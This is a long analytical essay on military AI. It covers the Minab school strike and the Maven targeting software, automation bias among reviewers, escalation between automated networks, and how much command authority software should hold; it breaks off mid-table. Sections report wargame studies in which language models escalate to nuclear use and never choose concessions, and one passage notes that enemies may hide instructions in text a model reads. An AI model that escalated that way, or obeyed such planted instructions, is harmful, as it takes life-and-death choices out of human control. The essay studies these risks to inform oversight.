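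Another officer described something close to Cummings's moral buffer: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point, since grief distorts judgement, but a reviewer who finds approval easy also has less reason to check the decision again.

### The school in Minab

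On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while other accounts report at least 175 deaths. The article's description of the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from unnamed officials. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to the defence secretary planned in October to withhold the inquiry's report until at least after the midterm elections. Committees in both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

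There is strong evidence that American missiles hit the school because of old data. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, describes missile fragments that experts matched to Tomahawks and video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. On the same day, The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error in the target list.

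Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and by 2018 the school had a football pitch and painted walls. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that the targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. Imagery from around 2019 should have shown the new walls. Either the imagery was older than reported, or the people who looked at it did not understand what had changed.

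People also missed several chances to correct the record. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. A review was customary but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have found the mistake.

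AI's role is the most disputed point. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* repeats the officials' allegation, but it cites the same Bloomberg reporting as The Free Press Journal, so neither independently confirms it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools, and describes human error as the key factor.

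*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. The base in Minab had probably been on a target list for years. Reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the last day or two before a strike, but with only old pictures they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti adds that software comparing old and new images, or just an internet search, might have found the school.

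On this evidence, people, not Maven, had labelled the school as a base. The label went into Maven with the other targets, and Maven listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. If the officials are right, staff then assumed the data was sound because the software flagged no problem. The students in the flight simulator made the same error when their aid failed to report an event.

CNN's sources complicate this account. If staff received alerts about old data, they ignored the warnings they supposedly expected from Maven. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program or reached different people. The Pentagon's report could clear this up.

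The officials also blame haste. The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. But a reviewer who had several hours and only the old picture would probably have approved the school as well. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new picture or search outside the database.

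Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council as having "accomplished nothing for human rights", which does not address the factual findings.

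### The Lantos Commission hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard witnesses on military AI and human rights. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they were concerned about more than weapons that select their own targets. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurred.

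Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would ask instead whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later.

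Chapa's questions suit Maven better than the usual argument about autonomous weapons does, because people still make the decision to launch. But unlike the five conditions, the questions concern the machine rather than the person using it. Reviewers could have just 20 seconds for each recommendation even if the system kept perfect records of them all.

### The case for machine help

Human judgement without AI is not a high standard to match. Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer (2000) tested 39 people, some of them from the Australian army. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they did as badly or worse on some tasks than they did with a blood-alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. Officers in the first days of a war may well be awake for longer.

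People have also made mistakes when their machines gave correct data. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civil identification code, but crew members in the control room reported that it was descending, as if to attack. The Navy's inquiry attributed this to stress and their expectation of an attack. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target.

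Supporters therefore expect AI to improve judgement as well as save time, and the Minab strike is partial evidence for their view. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. A similar function before the war might have saved the school, but nobody has published how many errors the new one catches or how many false alarms it raises.

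A controlled trial could test the claim that the software improves judgement. Officers would review similar cases, some containing planted errors, with and without the software, both at a calm pace and at the pace of a campaign. If it does improve judgement, officers using it should catch more of the errors, spend some of the time they save on doubtful cases, and perform as well when the number of cases doubles. Measuring only how quickly they finished would not test their judgement.

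The number of strikes also matters. If AI halves the rate of wrongful strikes but the force strikes three times as many targets, wrongful strikes rise by half. Albergotti compares military AI to driverless cars, which may have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale. The comparison is limited because a commuter still makes only two trips a day in a driverless car, while faster targeting lets a headquarters keep adding targets.

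### Help for reviewers

A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps most by looking at different evidence, and adds almost nothing by studying the same old photograph as the first. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator made about as many automation errors as people working alone. At Minab, someone from a civilian-harm team with a street map would probably have helped more than another targeting officer at a Maven screen. Military Times quotes a drone developer, Matviyuk, who favours more autonomy but says the people who verified such data "had already been cut from the chain".

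The design of the screen can affect how readily an officer questions a recommendation. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which can encourage people to defer to them. In a simulated sensor-to-shooter task, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) found that when usually reliable software made a mistake, people did worse if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. For targets where an error could kill many people, the screen could show the evidence and its date first, and reveal the recommendation only after the officer has formed a view.

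Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking them to give their own answer first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Soldiers will probably resent them too and look for ways around them. Commanders would do better to reserve these methods for dangerous or doubtful cases, and to make refusing a recommendation as quick as approving it.

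Training should include failures of the automated system. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more carefully than those who had only heard that it might. Five of the 24 still followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Targeting officers also need regular practice at building a target file by hand, for the same reason that pilots practise navigating without the map.

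Auditors can then measure whether the checking works. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because a good reviewer of very accurate software will rarely refuse. But if officers refused 1 per cent of recommendations and a later sample shows that 10 per cent were wrong, the officers caught at most a tenth of the errors. Skitka and colleagues found in another study that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy, which is a reason to tell officers about the audits.

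Airports test their screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could similarly plant false targets among its recommendations during exercises, with safeguards to keep them out of real orders. This would also make errors more common, which should help officers stay alert. If an officer catches all of 30 planted errors, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the officer misses fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. By repeating the test at 10, 30 and 80 cases an hour, a commander could learn the pace at which officers stop catching errors and slow the flow to match.

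## Two automated networks facing each other: the risk of unintended escalation

A commander can slow the work in their own headquarters but not in the opponent's. If both sides automate, each network reacts to the other, and together they may start a war that neither government wanted, even if both networks work as designed.

Two booksellers on Amazon had the same problem in 2011, with much less at stake. One seller's program priced a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's price, to stay slightly cheaper. The other seller's program charged about 1.27 times the first one's price. Either rule works well enough against ordinary competitors, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round until the book was listed at more than $23 million.

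Automated networks could cause both accidental and inadvertent escalation, meaning an increase in the intensity or extent of a conflict. Escalation is accidental if nobody meant to take the action that caused it, as when a weapon misfires. It is inadvertent if one side acts deliberately without realising that the other will see the action as a major step up.

### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "flash war" for fighting that machines escalate before people can stop it. He warned that stock exchanges can halt trading in a falling share but "battlefields lack these fail-safes" (CNAS, 2018). His argument rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

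The argument for this risk assumes that each side's system reacts to the other's actions. This is plainly true of air defence, jamming and cyber defence, but less true of planned strikes. Many of the targets the United States struck in Iran in 2026 were fixed sites, so strikes on them did not depend on what Iranian forces had done a minute earlier.

The argument also assumes that neither side knows the other's rules. Armed forces keep these rules secret because an enemy who knew exactly when a battery fires could exploit it. The secrecy also means that nobody can test the two systems together, which is how engineers would normally discover a loop like the booksellers'.

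Whether people can intervene in time depends on where the exchange takes place. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people cannot intervene in financial trades that take milliseconds. According to a summary by his interviewer, Rodriguez, he expects the adoption of AI to be fastest and most dangerous in cyber warfare, because logistics do not slow it down. At sea, a drone boat travelling at 30 knots needs an hour to cover 56 kilometres, so people have time to confer by telephone.

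The last premise, that nobody can undo the harm, is true of deaths but not of every exchange, since a force can replace a drone or restore a jammed link. Once people have died, a government may also find it politically hard to accept that the first shot was a mistake.

Competition could make this worse. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars fear a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans fear "hyperwar". In both, the pace of combat forces each side to hand control to machines. People might then struggle to end a war as well as to limit it.

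### The 2010 stock-market crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The two US market regulators reported that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

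The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices. After the crash, regulators added automatic halts for individual shares. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law sees these halts as a promising approach for military AI.

The flash crash supports the claim that programs that are sensible individually can cause harm when they interact. It is weaker evidence about war, partly because the exchange could halt all trading at once and reverse trades. No comparable authority can halt two armies or undo their attacks, which makes a flash war more dangerous than a flash crash. But armies have to move physical weapons and eventually run out of them, so a clash lasting seconds is less likely outside cyberspace and missile defence.

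Automatic halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the closure, and the regulator suspended the rule within a week. Two forces that expect an automatic pause may likewise hurry to attack before it begins.

### How replies add up

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the tendency to escalate. Suppose each reply is r times as intense as the action before it. After n replies, the intensity is:

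Iₙ = I₀ × rⁿ

| Size of each reply | What happens | At ten seconds a reply | At ten minutes a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the last action | Doubles in about four replies | 40 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Equal to the last action | Stays level | No change | No change |
| 0.8 times the last action | Halves in about three replies | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |

Speed amplifies restraint or escalation but does not by itself cause either. Two fast networks that reply with restraint end an incident sooner than two slow ones. But if each reply is stronger than the last, speed determines whether leaders can step in. Suppose leaders need half an hour to meet, and each reply is about 20% stronger than the one before. If replies come every ten minutes, there will be three in that time, and intensity will have risen by a factor of about 1.7. If they come every ten seconds, there could be 180, and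 both sides would run out of weapons long before the leaders met.

Replies can grow even if both sides intend only to match each other. If each network overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 per cent and replies in proportion, r is 1.2. People make the same kind of error. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues (2003) had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of about 38 per cent a turn, apparently because people feel a force they produce less strongly than the same force from outside.

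One side's restraint may not be enough to prevent escalation. If one network replies at 1.5 times the intensity of the last action and the other at 0.8 times, each pair of replies still raises the intensity by 20 per cent. For the exchange to die out, the restrained side would have to reply at less than two-thirds of the intensity of the last action. An exchange that dies out can still do a lot of damage. If both sides reply at 0.8 times, the incident and all the replies add up to five times the original incident (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If both reply at 0.95 times, the total is twenty times the original incident.

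The model treats intensity as a single number and r as fixed. In a real crisis, r would probably jump after the first deaths. It might also rise as responses get faster, because a network that responds in ten seconds leaves less time to discover that the attack was an accident or a false track.

### Wargames with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports an early wargame with automated forces. Human players signaled resolve through the level of autonomy they gave their systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

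One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen. A drone's setting also works as a signal only if the opponent notices it, and the opponent cannot see a configuration file the way it can see a crewed ship move closer.

A randomised experiment from early 2023 gives some evidence against the fear of unintended escalation. Researchers ran crisis games in which human players faced a rival great power with varying levels of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that these levels had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and that players generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This suggests that merely knowing about a rival's AI doesn't make people reckless. But the games tested how people react to uncertainty about a rival's AI, so they provide little evidence about two automated forces that react to each other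 within seconds.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began testing language models as national leaders in 2024, using models that are now well out of date. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each one control eight invented countries. All five showed statistically significant initial escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but they sometimes escalated suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

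Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. In each crisis, two models led rival countries and moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

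At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents lowered their own level of escalation after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lower step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. Under this rule, an action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

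The outcome depended on which models were paired as well as on each model. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini, playing each other, reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. In the reply model, r is a property of a pair of systems, so testing one system alone cannot reveal it.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline, where its median peak on Payne's scale, which ends at 1,000, was 900, compared with 175 in games without one. A model that looks restrained in an unhurried test may therefore act differently in a fast network, where time is short. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

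The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more intense action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore tended to lose territory, which may explain why no model did. Some instructions added pressure, such as a warning to a leader that "this opportunity may not come again".

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports quite different results. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict escalated to nuclear use.

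This suggests that the aim a staff gives a model may matter more than the model's general character. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, asked models single questions instead of having them play whole games. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

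The rate below 2 per cent is a share of decisions, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions for the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 48 per cent of games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain part of the gap, and the rivalry and scoring in Payne's games probably explain much of the rest.

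The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike less often in Japanese, and notes that Payne ran all his games in English.

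None of these experiments tested a fielded command system. Such a system would have its own instructions, data and restrictions, and a staff would discuss its output. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and nobody can check any player's behaviour against a real nuclear war between great powers. Repeated runs measure a model's behaviour more precisely, but they do not correct its bias.

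The simulations are also more about political advice than fast reactions. A flash war would more likely begin with trackers, jammers and interceptors that follow fixed rules, and having a language model play a president reveals little about how those systems behave. The results matter more for planning software. Drinkall describes one example, the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which uses language models to draft and wargame operations plans. Its users should test the complete system several times on each problem, with different aims and deadlines, before relying on its estimate of how an enemy will respond.

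### How automation might calm a crisis

Better sensors could prevent wars that start from false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had probably triggered the warning. A network that compared several kinds of sensor might have revealed the error without relying on one man's judgement, unless someone had fed it spoofed warnings.

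A state that hides mobile nuclear launchers depends on its enemy not finding them. Experts at a RAND workshop worried that better AI surveillance could convince states that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). RAND's paper adds that AI's perceived potential matters whether or not the capability exists.

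Machines can also follow rules of restraint without panic or a desire for revenge. A programmer can forbid a drone boat to fire first, and the boat will follow that rule as reliably after three days at sea as on the first morning. This is an advantage over a frightened crew, as long as the software correctly identifies who fired first.

A third argument is that losing a robot provokes less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but cancelled it, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that military officers and other professionals in wargames also responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

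The objection is that states take more risks when they stand to lose robots rather than soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons put fewer of the attacker's people in danger and so make attacking politically easier, which makes small conflicts between equal powers more likely, and that some of these will grow. In RAND's wargame, crewed systems also seemed to deter attacks better than robots, probably because an attacker knows that killing a crew would bring a stronger response. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, weighs both sides and concludes that automation makes unintended escalation more likely. The evidence from actual drone losses is more reassuring, but in all of those cases people decided how to respond.

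### The temptation to strike first

An automated network is a valuable target because disabling it may disable everything that depends on it. Suppose a government values continued peace at 10, a war in which it strikes first at 6 and a war in which the enemy strikes first at 0. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p). Striking first is worth 6, so it becomes the better choice once p exceeds 40 per cent.

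If a first strike on the enemy's network were effective enough to raise the value of striking first from 6 to 8, the threshold would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and a much weaker suspicion would justify an attack. If the government's own network could survive a first strike well enough to raise the value of being struck first from 0 to 4, the threshold would rise from 40 to about 67 per cent. Graceful degradation therefore makes a crisis safer as well as helping a force to fight. The enemy also gains less by attacking such a network, so both sides have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

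Attacks on command networks also risk unintended escalation because some satellites and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces (Acton 2018). An attacker who blinds one of these satellites to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

RAND researchers working for the US Air Force concluded that when deterrence fails, a single technology is usually an enabler rather than the main cause. They saw the greatest risk in combinations of technologies that aggravate older causes. Fast weapons, vulnerable networks and poor warning would be such a combination, especially during a dispute in which both governments already expected war.

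### Ways to slow an exchange

A delay rule would make a network wait before it retaliates. The warship with 8 seconds to decide has to fire at the incoming missile at once, but it can wait before attacking the launcher. Shooting down a missile does not hurt the other side, so a force could automate interception and still require a ten-minute wait and a senior officer's approval before a counter-attack.

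Such a rule helps even if only one side adopts it. In the reply model, if one network answers in ten seconds and the other waits ten minutes, four replies take about 20 minutes, instead of 40 seconds if both answered in ten. The delay also gives targets time to move. If mobile launchers stay in place for 40 minutes on average, with the same spread of short and long stays as in the earlier example, about 22 per cent of them would leave during those ten minutes. That loss seems acceptable in a border incident, but few commanders would accept it in the middle of a major war.

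Rival forces can also agree on how their machines should behave when they meet. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution in which the United States and China both sent large uncrewed forces into a crisis in the South China Sea. Present rules fit such forces badly because some require lookouts, which an uncrewed boat cannot have, and some agreements cover only crewed vessels and aircraft.

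Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who organised the game, recommends that the United States and its allies adopt safety rules even if China refuses. They would probably program their vehicles to follow such rules anyway, and predictable behaviour by even one side reduces confusion. Another advantage is that an opponent can see whether a boat keeps its distance, whereas neither side can easily inspect the other's software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation.

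A hotline lets one government tell another that a launch was an accident, which the opponent in Payne's games did not know. It works only if somebody answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officers on both sides should therefore practise using the line when there is no crisis, and a delay rule should give them enough time to reach each other.

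For nuclear weapons, the main proposal is that people should decide whether to use them. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. These statements do not prevent software from influencing the warnings and options that reach a leader, or give the leader more time. A missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Leaders can wait and check a warning if enough of their own weapons, such as those on submarines at sea, would survive an attack.

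## How much authority to give the network: proposals and rules

Any force that uses a sensor-to-effector network has to decide which choices the software may make and which stay with people. If nobody decides this openly, the software's default settings will determine it. A force can limit a machine before a crisis begins, for example with a delay rule or an order that a drone boat must never fire first.

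### Whether a network can command

Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, divides command into five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Software can make decisions, and a force can give it a kind of authority if other machines and soldiers follow its instructions. But software cannot be accountable, because nobody can demote it or put it on trial. By this definition, it can only exercise control for a person who remains responsible. A draft text for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons included a similar statement, that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed.

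The definition settles who is responsible, but it does not stop a network from making the choices that matter. Suppose a general signs a plan that software drafted, with targets that software ranked from reports that software selected. The general is legally in command and may have decided very little. It is more useful to ask which choices the general has delegated:

- A task: a person fixes what to do and how, and the software does it.
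- A choice of means: a person fixes the result, and the software picks the route, sensor or weapon.
- A choice of target: the software decides what the force attacks, within a description that a person has given it.
- A choice of aim: the software decides what the force is trying to achieve.

| | Ship self-defence | Drone swarm searching an area | AI-drafted campaign plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Track everything in radar range | Photograph every part of the area | Turn the commander's outline into a timetable |
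| Means | Which interceptor goes to which missile | Which drone covers which sector | Which units and weapons to use, and in what order |
| Target | Which tracks count as incoming missiles | Which objects to approach | Which bridges, bases and headquarters to attack |
| Aim | Fixed: protect the ship | Fixed: find the launchers | What counts as success |

When a ship's crew switches its defences to automatic, the system chooses both what to target and how. This authority is narrow, because very few objects fly at a warship at 700 metres per second. Most of the remaining danger comes from mislabelled tracks, as when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003.

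An unarmed search swarm can choose its own routes with little risk beyond collisions and wasted time. If the force then arms the drones, the software that chose which objects to approach may choose which to attack, even though nobody has changed the program. Permission should therefore apply to a specific combination of software and effector, so that software approved for search needs separate approval before it is used with explosives.

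Letting software draft the campaign plan delegates the most authority, even though that software never fires anything. Suppose a commander wants the enemy to stop attacking merchant ships. The software has to compare plans by a number, and the staff choose the share of missile launchers destroyed. The plan that destroys the most launchers will then rank first, even if it brings a neighbouring country into the war. The scoring rule has changed the commander's aim, though nobody meant to delegate it, and a person could approve every strike in the plan without noticing the change.

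### Smaller staffs with AI agents

Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the US Marine Corps University and a reserve Army officer, would delegate much of the staff's work to AI agents and leave the decisions to people. In an article republished by Asia Times, he argues that large headquarters are now dangerous. Their radio emissions stand out on satellite images, and Russia's losses of command posts in Ukraine show that artillery and drones can destroy a stationary headquarters. He proposes a small team that uses AI agents to read doctrine, draft plans, play the enemy and vary the assumptions. The officers would spend the time saved on "what if" questions and on ways to tell whether a plan is working.

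Jensen led a team at the think tank CSIS that compared designs for such a staff on three problems in a war over Taiwan: a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion across the strait. The team preferred the Adaptive Staff Model, which is based on the work of the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Its agents keep revising a menu of options as data arrives, and the commander considers, refines and carries them out. Jensen writes that this design outperformed the alternatives on each problem, with several AI models, but he gives no scores. Comparing designs in scenarios also can't show how a tired staff under attack would use the agents.

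He himself warns that general-purpose models contain more knowledge of popular culture than of war, and that officers without the right training tend to use them as a substitute for thinking. He therefore wants officers to learn how agents work and how to build them. He considers this the most important reform, ahead of more computing power and better cyber security.

Continuous planning also makes approval harder to define. If agents revise a plan every ten minutes, the plan a commander approved at eight o'clock has changed 24 times by noon. Each change may be small, but the changes could add up to a plan the commander would have refused. A staff could require fresh approval whenever a revision adds a new kind of target, crosses a boundary or moves more than a set number of troops.

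### Machines as subordinates

Hepworth and colleagues would go further than Jensen, since their "meaningful human command" treats machines like subordinates under mission command, an approach that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander can establish the intent, assign roles, set constraints and monitor progress with machines too. But mission command also makes demands on the subordinate, and the analogy is much weaker there.

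Australian doctrine describes a commander's intent as a short statement of purpose, method and end state. Subordinates fill in the rest from training and common sense, as the Marine captain did when he heard about the enemy column. Language models come closer to this than software that scores plans against a fixed mission, because they can often infer unwritten restrictions. They can also take an instruction too far. In League and Dawson's simulated border dispute, an order to settle the dispute on one side's terms led to nuclear use. A general given the same order would probably have asked the government whether it meant the order literally.

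Officers often guard against misunderstandings with a back-brief, in which subordinates explain, before they start, how they intend to carry out an order. Software can do something similar by drawing its plan on a map. The commander can then catch a misreading of the order that affects the plan, but not one that appears only after the situation has changed and the machine has to act without further instructions.

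Trust is another difficulty. The doctrine ties it to competence at the assigned task, and commanders usually build it by giving a new lieutenant small jobs before large ones. What they learn about the lieutenant stays useful because the lieutenant remains the same person. A force that replaces its AI model within 30 days of each new release loses much of that knowledge every time.

The analogy is weakest on accountability. Under the law of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A machine cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty intent, so prosecutors would have to prove that the commander was personally at fault. This leaves a partial gap in accountability. The state is still responsible for an unlawful attack, and a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it is likely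 to hit may be at fault for that decision alone.

A commander also cannot assume that software will stay within its orders, because an enemy may hide new instructions in the text a language model reads. Human subordinates exceed their orders too, and mission command expects them to depart from the letter of an order when circumstances change. But a lieutenant who wrongly exceeds an order usually affects one unit, while many copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day.

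The analogy is therefore more useful for listing the commander's duties than for describing the machine. It makes sense for a commander to state the aim, set limits and monitor the result when using software, but not to expect loyalty or good judgement from it in an unforeseen situation, at least without much better evidence.

### Approval of each attack, or of none

Campaigners want people to keep choosing the targets, especially when the target is a person. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Many governments support a ban on weapons that can kill without a human's final order to fire.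 In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) relays a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate one.

This position is less absolute than its opponents sometimes suggest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, but it would allow others against "military objectives by nature", which include missiles and tanks (ICRC, 2026). This rule would probably allow a ship's automatic defence against missiles, but it would prohibit an armed swarm that searched a town for fighters.

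Campaigners give several reasons for requiring a human choice before an autonomous weapon strikes. Whoever switches on the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a mistake, and armed groups and criminals could acquire the technology. These are strong reasons, but requiring a human choice does not guarantee a good one. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds satisfies a rule that requires only approval, so the rule would also have to require that the officer has the information, time and power to refuse.

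In *Humanity's Last Order*, the military historian James Lacey (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. He predicts that after 2030 AI will fight at least the decisive early battles alone, and that any country that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects it by 2035 at the latest, based mainly on forecasts by AI company leaders. He also argues that officers will need a deeper understanding of war, since AI would make the commander's intent more important.

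The mobile missile launcher example gives Lacey's argument limited support. With fast staff software, removing a five-minute approval raised the chance of catching the launcher from 47 to 53 per cent. If better AI also cut the time to find it from ten minutes to one, the chance would be 59 per cent with approval and 67 per cent without. Eight percentage points matter in a war, but they hardly mean that the side with approvals must lose, and an AI as capable as Lacey expects could also prepare the officer's decision much faster. His case is stronger for missile defence and cyber warfare, where people often have only seconds.

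| Position | Choice of means | Choice of target | Choice of aim |
|---|---|---|---|
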